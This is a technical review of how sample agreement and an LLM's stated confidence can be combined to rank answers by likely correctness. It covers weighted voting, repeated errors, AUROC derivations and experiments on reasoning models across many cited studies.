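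Their measure of the useful kind pairs each right response with each wrong response to the same question and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. It is in effect an AUROC restricted to pairs from the same question, and chance is 50%. On this measure, shown in the table's second-to-last column, the four signals rank in the same order as they do by gains from voting. Four signals are a small sample, but the explanation also follows from how the vote is computed, because any confidence shared by all answers to a question cancels out.

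The same arithmetic shows why a weighted vote can choose an answer well but score it poorly. In the example of easy and hard questions, stated confidence identifies exactly which answers to distrust. The weighted vote discards that information, while an average of agreement and stated confidence keeps it.

Differences in confidence between responses to the same question partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two human evaluators read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without knowing the model's confidence or the right answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. One common sign was a solution that matched none of the answer options.

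T matters a great deal for ratings from 0 to 100. With T left at 1, weighting lowered accuracy by 0.3% at five samples, 1.4% at ten and 2.6% at thirty. This is probably because a sample rated 95 counts about 148 times as much as one rated 90, so the most confident sample nearly always decides the answer. Choosing the most confident sample outright also did worse than a plain vote, by 4.5% at ten samples with P(True).

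Taubenfeld and colleagues fitted T for each model and signal on a tenth of the questions, which requires labelled answers. Using the ratings directly as vote weights, without T, gained 0.7% with five samples and 0.4% with ten, nearly as much as the fitted version. A user without labelled answers therefore loses little by leaving T out.

### How often weighting changes the answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain in a small experiment, reported in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They drew 16 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight classification tasks that included judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and answering general-knowledge questions. Accuracy was 73.1% with a plain vote. It was 75.3% when each answer counted as three, two or one votes, depending on whether the model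 described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain. When the model instead gave a confidence score from 0 to 10, and that score was used as the number of votes, accuracy was 78.3%.

The plain vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the gain of 5.2 percentage points may not come entirely from the weights. A fairer baseline would give equal weight to the same samples that came with scores, but the paper does not report one. In separate tests on open-weight models, removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged. This makes the prompt a less likely explanation but does not rule it out for gpt-4.1-nano. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as evidence that the scores are calibrated.

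In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by applying both votes to the same answers. They studied agents that search for documents over many steps before answering, using five models: gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and Tongyi-DeepResearch. Each model attempted every question eight times, and after each attempt they asked it in a follow-up call for its confidence from 0 to 100. The table averages their results over the five models.

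| Benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 49.6% | 55.2% | 5 | 0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 70.4% | 72.1% | 3 | 2 |
| GAIA | 80.6% | 81.2% | 3 | 2 |
| FRAMES | 87.2% | 86.4% | 1 | 2 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting by stated confidence raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and the gain was largest where the plain vote was weakest. Individual results varied widely, with Kimi-K2.5 rising from 52.8% to 60.4% on BrowseComp and Tongyi-DeepResearch falling from 79.6% to 73.8% on GAIA. Most benchmarks contributed 150 questions or fewer, so a difference of less than a point may reflect a single question. Kook and colleagues proposed weighting each answer by how many of its words appear in a document the agent retrieved. This worked better than stated confidence and beat the plain vote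 in all 20 combinations.

Weighting votes by stated confidence may add little accuracy even when a model has been trained to state its confidence better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward for correct answers and report that weighting votes by the resulting confidence improved both accuracy and calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for confidence trained without reinforcement learning. With 16 samples per question on TriviaQA, a plain vote was right 78.59% of the time, a weighted vote 79.05% and the most confident sample 77.75%. At least one of the 16 samples was right on 87.19% of the questions, so weighting achieved only about a twentieth of the gain possible from picking a correct sample whenever there was one.

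One reason for such small gains is that weighted and plain votes rarely disagree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared them on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The two votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five did, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, response length and the number of hedging words, not from a stated percentage, so the result is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

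The effect of weighting also depends on how much the samples disagree. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared plain votes with votes weighted by a measure of certainty internal to the model, on questions about audio recordings. The two performed about the same where the samples largely agreed. Weighting added 1.2 to 2.4 points at medium disagreement and 2.1 to 2.8 points at high disagreement, where the plain vote was right 32% of the time.

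When all the samples agree, no weighting can change the answer, so stated confidence is needed only to judge how far to trust it. That requires combining the confidence with agreement in some way other than a weighted vote.

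## When the two signals carry different information

The usual argument for combining agreement with stated confidence is that each signal can catch some errors the other misses, so a score built from both should rank answers better than either does alone. Agreement cannot reveal an error that every sample repeats, but a model asked to judge its own answer may catch some of these errors. Sampling can show that an answer would change if the user asked again, which stated confidence misses because it comes from a single run. The argument assumes that the model often states lower confidence in its unanimous wrong answers than in its unanimous right ones, since an average of the two signals can expose a unanimous wrong answer only when this is true.

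The most doubtful claim is that models detect errors they repeat across samples. A misconception that produces the same wrong answer in every sample may also lead the model to express confidence in that answer.

### What makes signals complementary

Two signals are complementary when each helps separate right answers from wrong ones even if the other is already known. For agreement A and another signal S, P(right | A, S) must differ from P(right | A) for some answers, and from P(right | S) for some answers.

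Sample agreement and stated confidence can each help predict whether an answer is right, even when combining them predicts no better than agreement alone. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are right. On another 100 questions the samples split, and 40 of the majority answers are right. The model's stated confidence is higher on average for the unanimous answers, but within each group it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

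| Samples | Endorsed answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 72 of 90 right | 8 of 10 right |
| Split | 12 of 30 right | 28 of 70 right |

Endorsed answers are right 70% of the time and rejected ones 45%, so the verdict alone helps predict whether an answer is right. It adds nothing once the agreement is known, because unanimous answers are right 80% of the time and split ones 40%, whichever verdict they get. The verdict would add information if, out of 100 unanimous answers, the model endorsed 80, of which 72 were right, and rejected 20, of which 8 were right. Endorsed unanimous answers would then be right 90% of the time and rejected ones 40%.

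A low correlation between two signals does not make them complementary, since a random number is uncorrelated with agreement and adds nothing to it. In tests on open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between a model's stated confidence and the internal probability it gave its answer. Stated confidence might therefore contain extra information about correctness or might just be noisy, and the correlation cannot show which.

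Two good signals will correlate to some extent simply because both are higher for right answers. For example, if half the answers are right, two signals with bell-shaped distributions and AUROCs of 0.75 will correlate at about 0.19 overall, even if they vary independently among right answers and among wrong ones. Judging how much two signals overlap therefore requires measuring their correlation within each group.

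### A simple model of two signals

The bell-curve model applied earlier to BSDetector's results can be extended by letting the two signals correlate. The model is only an illustration, since real confidence scores do not follow its assumptions closely. Each signal has a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. Right answers average d₁ higher than wrong ones on the stronger signal and d₂ higher on the weaker one, so d₁ ≥ d₂. Within each group, the correlation between the signals is ρ. A single signal with separation d has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

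Now add r times the weaker signal to the stronger one. For a random right answer and a random wrong one, the difference in this score has mean d₁ + rd₂ and variance 2(1 + r² + 2ρr), so the AUROC is

Φ((d₁ + rd₂) / √(2(1 + r² + 2ρr))).

This exceeds the stronger signal's Φ(d₁/√2) when (d₁ + rd₂)/√(1 + r² + 2ρr) is greater than d₁. Writing q for d₂/d₁, dividing by d₁ and squaring gives

(1 + rq)² > 1 + r² + 2ρr.

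Expanding the square, cancelling the 1s and dividing by r, which is positive, turns this into

r(1 − q²) < 2(q − ρ).

Both conditions for a useful combination follow from this inequality. If q is below 1, the left side is positive, so the right side must be too. The weaker signal therefore earns a positive weight only if

d₂/d₁ > ρ.

When that holds, a small enough r always helps. Equal weights mean r = 1, which turns the inequality into (q + 1)² > 2(1 + ρ), or

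d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1.

Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, study the same problem for medical tests. They use a formula by Su and Liu for the AUROC of the best weighted sum, which in this model is

Φ(√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (2(1 − ρ²)))).

When ρ = 0, it reduces to the earlier formula. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the correlation grows. Its last two columns give the AUROC that a weaker signal must exceed for the combination to outperform a stronger signal with an AUROC of 0.80.

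| ρ | Two signals of AUROC 0.75, combined | Needed with the best weights | Needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Between the two thresholds, giving the weaker signal some weight helps, but an equal average does worse than the stronger signal alone. For example, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 and ρ = 0.5, equal weights lower the AUROC to 0.785, while the best weights, at r of about 0.18, raise it only to 0.802. A signal's spread acts as part of its weight, so an equal average of the raw scores would be close to the best weighting if agreement happened to vary about six times as widely as stated confidence.

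If d₂/d₁ is below ρ, the best weight on the weaker signal is negative. Suppose the stronger signal has an AUROC of 0.75, the weaker one has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, and their correlation is 0.5. Subtracting half of the weaker signal raises the AUROC to 0.78, as much as adding a second signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would at the same correlation. The subtraction helps because it removes some of the noise the two signals share. The signals are therefore complementary under the definition above, but an average with weights between 0 and 1 cannot achieve this gain.

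When markers are normal and have equal covariances in both groups, no nonlinear combination does better than the best linear one (*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019)).

 

Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues also simulated skewed signals and found broadly the same effects of correlation. Real scores differ from the model most clearly at the top of the agreement scale, where unanimous answers tie and only stated confidence can rank them.

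### Errors that every sample repeats

A repeated error is a wrong answer that most or all samples give. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, counting a wrong answer as a repeated error only if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. At temperature 1, the samples for some of these errors would probably have disagreed.

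One study counted the errors of nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many errors that repeated across samples, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Wrong answers with high agreement can be very common on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran gpt-4.1 got high agreement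 while at most 30% of the samples were right. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors did not depend on one wording.

Ding suspects that a few of the questions have wrong answer keys, which would inflate these figures. Confident errors were still common in a smaller check on newer models, which used ten samples on each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached agreement of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

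*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar failure among answers with high token probabilities. Among those averaging at least 0.95, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

### Whether a model vouches for its misconceptions

Tan and colleagues also tested how well several signals distinguish right answers from repeated errors and, separately, from errors that vary. One signal was semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over different meanings and so is low when agreement is high. Another was P(True), the probability a model gives to the verdict "true" when assessing an answer of its own. The table shows each signal's AUROCs, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

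| Signal | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on repeated errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. P(True) is the more informative test. It did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones for every model and dataset, so the models did tend to express confidence in their misconceptions, though less than in right answers. Results ranged from 0.53, near chance, for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ to 0.75 for the Mistral model on TriviaQA.

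An AUROC of 0.61 is weak, but it is better than the 0.5 that a tie scores. If 30% of all right–wrong pairs consist of two unanimous answers, agreement alone ties on those pairs. A self-assessment that ranks 61% of them correctly, used only to break the ties, would raise the overall AUROC by 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.03. At 0.72, the gain would be about 0.07. These estimates are rough because Tan and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to unanimous right answers, and because a black-box verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is coarser than P(True).

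Evidence on newer models mostly concerns errors in general. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers by models from six developers on research tasks. Under its original scoring, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence (72%) had a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional rescoring reduced the number of wrong answers and lowered the share to about 50%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also reports that stated confidence did not reliably separate right from wrong answers across model families. However, in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for one model. That model repeated four of its nine errors in every extra sample, so an AUROC this high is possible only if it was less sure of those four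 than of most of its right answers.

Research on models' internals suggests why they so often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Substituting a plausible wrong answer shifted the confidence about as much as substituting the correct one.

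Models can be confident in a wrong answer even when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of such errors, depending on the model, prompt and measure. A separate question might bring out that knowledge, but it would be unlikely to help a model that had learned only the misconception. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. These detected repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations therefore contained more information about the errors than the models' verdicts revealed, but a black-box user cannot access them.

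### Instability that stated confidence leaves out

The argument for combining also needs agreement to add something to stated confidence. It assumes that right answers recur more than wrong ones, which Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call the consistency hypothesis. In its most usable form, the hypothesis is that a right sample resembles the other samples for the same question more than a wrong sample does. They found that this widely held across eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries. The hypothesis concerns averages, so it can be true of a dataset that also contains many repeated errors.

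Tan and colleagues' results on varying errors support this part of the argument well. Semantic entropy beat P(True) for all four models on both datasets, with averages of 0.85 against 0.74 on SciQ and 0.91 against 0.84 on TriviaQA. The argument also predicts the reversal they found on repeated errors, where P(True) did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

A model's stated confidence can be high even when its answers vary widely between samples. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, asked LLaMA-3.1-70B factual questions, including 3,000 with a single right answer. On those 3,000, its stated confidence averaged 94.8%, while its sample agreement averaged 51.3% and its accuracy 48.0%. A likely reason is that the model states its confidence after producing one answer, without access to the different answers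 it would give in other runs.

Sampling can also miss the effects of how a question is presented, because every sample answers the same prompt. When Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 56% of the questions, and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini's did so on 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Samples can therefore agree on a letter partly because of the option's position, and drawing more samples from the same prompt won't reveal this.

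### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when most samples are right, if the question has more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 samples, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the samples are right, agreement is only 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen. When they asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 right samples were acetaminophen, so agreement was 0.9.

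They built a benchmark of 12,000 questions to measure the effect, each with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a given award within a range of years, so widening the range adds right answers and changes little else. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, in percent. The last column gives the score from a vote weighted by stated confidence.

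| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement | Stated confidence | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 47.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 | 36.4 |

As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, accuracy rose by 13.7 points and agreement fell by 15.4. Weighting the votes by stated confidence did almost nothing to prevent the fall, because confidence was high nearly everywhere and so barely changed their relative size. An equal average of the two signals would have fallen from 73.1 to 64.1, a smaller drop but still in the wrong direction.

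Ranking suffers when a dataset mixes both kinds of question, because right answers to open questions score below wrong answers to narrow ones. Wang and colleagues found that AUROC fell for most methods as they mixed in questions with more right answers. Methods that asked the model to judge a given answer in a separate call were steadier, since a model can rate both acetaminophen and ibuprofen as correct. However, these methods did not rank answers especially well overall. The problem was also worse for the larger model. Agreement fell by only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned fewer of the alternatives.

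In earlier work, *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) found that consistency between responses still predicted correctness when questions had several answers. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models on 2,042 such questions. Their result probably differs from that of Wang and colleagues because they asked for all the right answers, so two good responses should contain the same list, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for any one. Users may avoid much of the problem if they can rephrase a question to request the full list.

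### Stated confidence that barely varies

If a model states the same confidence c for every answer, the combined score is w × agreement + (1 − w) × c. The stated confidence adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking and the AUROC are the same as for agreement alone. Calibration can still improve or worsen, because the scores move towards c.

Models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three models marked psychology assignments from three British universities and stated their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100. The table covers about 4,100 calls per model, on 153 assignments with 27 prompts each. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and the size of the model's error relative to the human mark, which would be negative if confidence were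 a useful signal.

| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Most common value | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.43 | 62 (56% of calls) | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 2.97 | 85 (47%) | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.13 | 78 (39%) | 0.113 |

Claude's confidence had no linear correlation with its errors. Gemini and GPT gave slightly higher confidence when their marks were further from the human mark. Corsi and colleagues left these numbers out of their analysis.

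Adding agreement would not have made a combined score reliable here. When each model marked 165 of the assignments five times at temperature 0, its marks barely varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.05 for Claude, 0.01 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT. But in the main test the models' marks were off by more than 7 on average. Temperature 0 suppresses variation, so samples at a higher temperature might have been more informative.

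Stated confidence can be useful even when its values vary little. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested small models on 2,100 decisions about whether students' explanations in mathematics met a given criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence had an AUROC of 0.857, although its standard deviation was only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much wider than Claude Opus 4.6's 0.054 in the marking study. Haiku was also less confident on decisions where human experts disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three distinct confidence values, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and still had an AUROC of 0.678.

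In an average of raw scores, such small differences mostly break ties. With five samples and exact matching, agreement moves in steps of 0.2, so at equal weights, two answers with different agreement can switch order only if their stated confidences differ by more than 0.2. Rescaling both signals to the same spread magnifies tiny differences in stated confidence until they count as much as agreement. This helps with a signal like Haiku's but does harm if the differences are noise. In the two-signal model, giving equal weight to pure noise lowers AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68.

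A signal that tends to be higher for wrong answers does more damage. If its AUROC is 0.45 and it is independent of agreement within each group, the AUROC of the equal average falls to 0.65. Giving such a signal positive weight can help only if it is negatively correlated with agreement within the groups. Reversing its sign would help in principle, but the user would first need labelled answers to establish its direction. For a correlation as small as Gemini's 0.049, that would take about 1,600 independent answers.

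## Adding one more sample to stated confidence in reasoning models

Each further sample from a reasoning model requires another long chain of thought, so someone who already has one answer and its stated confidence must decide whether a second sample is worth generating and how to score the pair. Del and colleagues designed their experiment around that decision. They found that two samples scored by both agreement and stated confidence usually ranked answers better than eight samples scored by either signal alone, although the largest gain they report overstates how much combining the signals contributed.

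### Three models, 17 tasks and ten samples per question

The models were gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. All three are open-weight and moderate in size, which made it practical to sample them many times.

The three mathematics tasks were GSM8K, the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition for American high-school students. The eight STEM tasks were GPQA Diamond and seven MMLU-Pro subjects, including biology and engineering. The humanities group consisted of six more MMLU-Pro subjects, including law, history and business.

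Each sample could be up to 60,000 tokens long and ended with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The prompt told the model to treat its answer as final and to rate how certain it felt, paying attention to its own hesitation and self-correction.

Del and colleagues collected ten samples per question. To estimate how well K samples would do, they drew K of the ten at random for each question, scored the majority answer and computed the AUROC over all questions in a task. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. They computed agreement, mean stated confidence and the equal average of the two as in the earlier five-sample example, and broke ties for the majority answer at random.

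The paper's error margins cover how much the AUROC varied between draws, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. At eight samples, they also understate the effect of sampling, because any two draws of eight from the same ten share at least six samples.

### Results with one to eight samples

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks in each group and over the three models.

| Domain | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
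|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| STEM | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| STEM | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
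| Humanities | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Averaging more stated confidences helped, especially in mathematics, but in other subjects nearly all of the improvement came within the first five samples. Agreement started lower and improved faster. Its averages stayed below those of stated confidence, but by eight samples it scored higher on AIME, physics, engineering and law, with a wide gap on law (0.668 for agreement against 0.594 for stated confidence).

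Adding a second sample improved the confidence score but not accuracy, because when two samples disagree, a random tie-break is as likely to discard the right answer as the wrong one. In mathematics, accuracy was 89.6% with either one or two samples and 91.9% with eight.

### How much of the gain comes from combining

The paper's headline result is a gain of 0.129 in mathematics, from 0.713 with one stated confidence to 0.842 with the two-sample combination. Some of that gain comes from having a second sample, since averaging two stated confidences without an agreement term already gives 0.734. With two samples in both cases, adding agreement raises the score by 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in STEM and 0.045 in the humanities.

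The mathematics figure still owes a lot to AIME.

| Task | Questions | Stated confidence, 2 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.777 |
| AIME | 60 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.895 |

AIME has 2% of the questions but makes up a third of the mathematics average. Adding sample agreement to stated confidence produced a gain of 0.223 on AIME, compared with 0.044 and 0.058 on the two larger tasks. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics is 0.051, close to the gains in STEM and the humanities.

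The AIME numbers are also very uncertain. With five or eight samples, gpt-oss-20b got only about one of the 60 problems wrong. With a single wrong answer, the AUROC is the share of right answers that score above it, so one question determines the result. The reported margin for this model's stated confidence on AIME is 0.21 with one sample and 0.23 with two.

A fairer measure compares the combination with whichever single signal did better on the same task with the same number of samples. By that measure, the combination won on all 17 tasks. With two samples, its lead averaged about 0.045, ranging from 0.031 on business to 0.069 on AIME. With eight, its lead averaged about 0.036. When the three models are counted separately, the combination led in all 51 model-task pairs with two samples and in 48 with eight. The exceptions were a tie on philosophy for gpt-oss-20b and slight losses to stated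 confidence on GPQA Diamond for gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

These gains are much smaller than 0.129 but far more consistent than one would expect from random variation in sampling. They also require no samples beyond the second, because the same two responses supply the agreement and both stated confidences.

Del and colleagues also claim that combining the two signals with two samples outperforms either signal alone with eight. This is true of all three domain averages and of 14 tasks. The exceptions are AIME (0.895 against 0.900 for agreement), GPQA Diamond (0.803 against 0.808 for stated confidence) and law (0.654 against 0.668 for agreement). On GSM8K the combination led by only 0.002. A safer claim is that the combination with two samples roughly matched or beat either signal alone with eight, using about a quarter of the compute.

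They also conclude that the signals complement each other best in mathematics, but most of that difference comes from AIME. With eight samples, the gain from adding agreement was 0.038 on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 0.049 on GSM8K, against averages of 0.037 in STEM and 0.044 in the humanities. Their related finding, that extra samples help more in mathematics, is better supported. Going from two to eight samples raised the combined score's AUROC by 0.032 on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 0.047 on GSM8K, but by only about 0.02 in STEM and the humanities.

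### Other ways to spend a second call

Del and colleagues compared the stated-confidence prompt used for their main results with two others, one that simply asked for a number and one that told the model to check its reasoning first. In mathematics, the main prompt had an AUROC of 0.694, and the simple request reached 0.732. Del and colleagues note that simpler wording helped substantially on AIME. Some of the headline gain therefore made up for a weak baseline that a shorter prompt would also have improved.

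They also tried self-assessment, giving the model its full reasoning and answer in a separate call and asking for a confidence. This call could use another 60,000 tokens, so it is a direct alternative to drawing a second sample. The comparison below uses the same tasks for both methods: physics, health and GPQA Diamond for STEM, and psychology, business and law for the humanities.

| Domain | Best self-assessment prompt | Two samples, combined |
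|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| STEM | 0.764 | 0.796 |
| Humanities | 0.718 | 0.751 |

In all three domains, using the second call for a fresh attempt worked better than using it for a self-assessment. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the self-assessment was used alone, while the two samples provided a mix of signals. The paper does not report results for averaging a self-assessment with the stated confidence from the first call, which would have taken about as much compute.

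The wording of the self-assessment prompt affected the results even though the model read the same reasoning each time. In mathematics, asking it to judge whether the steps were valid gave 0.738, while asking it to look for hedging language gave 0.676. Del and colleagues infer that the reasoning contains more information about correctness than some prompts bring out.

### Why the weight hardly matters

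The results so far use equal weights for agreement and stated confidence. Del and colleagues also varied the weight from 0 to 1. In every domain, and with two, five or eight samples, the AUROC was nearly flat except at the extremes, where only one signal is used and the AUROC fell. They conclude that an equal average is good enough and that the gain depends on having both signals, not on tuning the weight.

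The following derivation for two samples suggests why. It is not in their paper, and it assumes that stated confidences are close together.

With two samples, the agreement for the chosen answer is either 1 or 0.5. Let w be the weight on agreement. A unanimous answer with mean stated confidence c scores w + (1 − w)c, and a split answer with stated confidence d scores 0.5w + (1 − w)d. The split answer ranks higher only if

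d − c > w / (2(1 − w)).

At w = 0.5, the split answer needs a stated confidence more than 0.5 higher. At w = 0.7, it would need to be 1.17 higher, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that all stated confidences lie between 0.8 and 1. A split answer's stated confidence can then exceed a unanimous answer's by at most 0.2, so the split answer cannot rank higher once w / (2(1 − w)) reaches 0.2, which happens at w = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Every weight from 0.29 to just below 1 ranks unanimous answers above split ones and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group. The ranking and the AUROC are therefore the same across this range, so w needs no tuning within it. At w = 1, stated confidence no longer orders the answers within each group, and the AUROC drops to that of agreement alone.

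Reasoning models tend to state a narrow range of confidences. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from each of three small open-weight models. Each model mostly stated one of a few high values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. When agreement and stated confidence are weighted equally, a split answer can score higher than a unanimous one only if the unanimous answer's mean confidence is below 0.5, so this would rarely happen with models like these. The larger models in the main experiment may have used a somewhat wider range.

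More samples make the steps between levels of agreement smaller, so stated confidence can more easily change the order set by agreement. With K samples and stated confidences that span a range s, the order stops changing once the weight on agreement reaches Ks/(1 + Ks).

| Samples | Confidences span 0.2 | Confidences span 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

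With eight samples, an equal average therefore ranks some answers with seven votes above answers with eight. This probably changes the AUROC little, because accuracy differs less between neighbouring levels of agreement than between two samples that agree and two that disagree.

When the weight on agreement is very low, stated confidence ranks the answers and agreement only breaks ties. Ties are common when many answers share the same few confidence values, which may be why the curve stays high until the weight is almost zero.

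### How two modest signals make a better one

Tie-breaking also explains how agreement with an AUROC of 0.661 and stated confidence with 0.811 could combine to reach 0.855 on MMLU-Pro mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that both samples agree on 95% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. Now pair a random right answer with a random wrong one:

- In 35% of pairs the right answer is unanimous and the wrong one split, so agreement ranks them correctly.
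- In 3% of pairs the reverse is true, and agreement ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 62% the two answers tie.

Counting each tie as half gives agreement an AUROC of 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, which matches the measured value. If stated confidence orders 80% of the tied pairs correctly, the combined AUROC becomes 0.35 + 0.62 × 0.8, or about 0.85. Agreement over two samples thus orders only about a third of the pairs, but almost always correctly, and stated confidence is used to order the rest. Nearly all the tied pairs include a wrong answer that the model gave twice.

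### Correlation between the signals

Del and colleagues offer a different explanation of the gains, based on Kendall's rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence. This statistic measures how consistently the two signals put pairs of questions in the same order. It is 1 if they always do, −1 if they never do and near 0 if the signals are unrelated. The correlation was lowest with two samples and rose steadily as samples were added. It was also lower in mathematics than elsewhere. Because combining the signals helped most with few samples and in mathematics, Del and colleagues infer that the signals carry different information at first and converge as samples are added.

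Noise may explain part of the pattern. Agreement over two samples is a noisy estimate of how often the model would repeat its answer, and noise lowers any correlation. With more samples, both averages become less noisy, so the correlation rises even if the underlying information stays the same. The models were also right more often in mathematics, at about 90% against 66% in the humanities. Right answers raise both signals, which adds to the correlation, but this effect shrinks when nearly all the answers are right.

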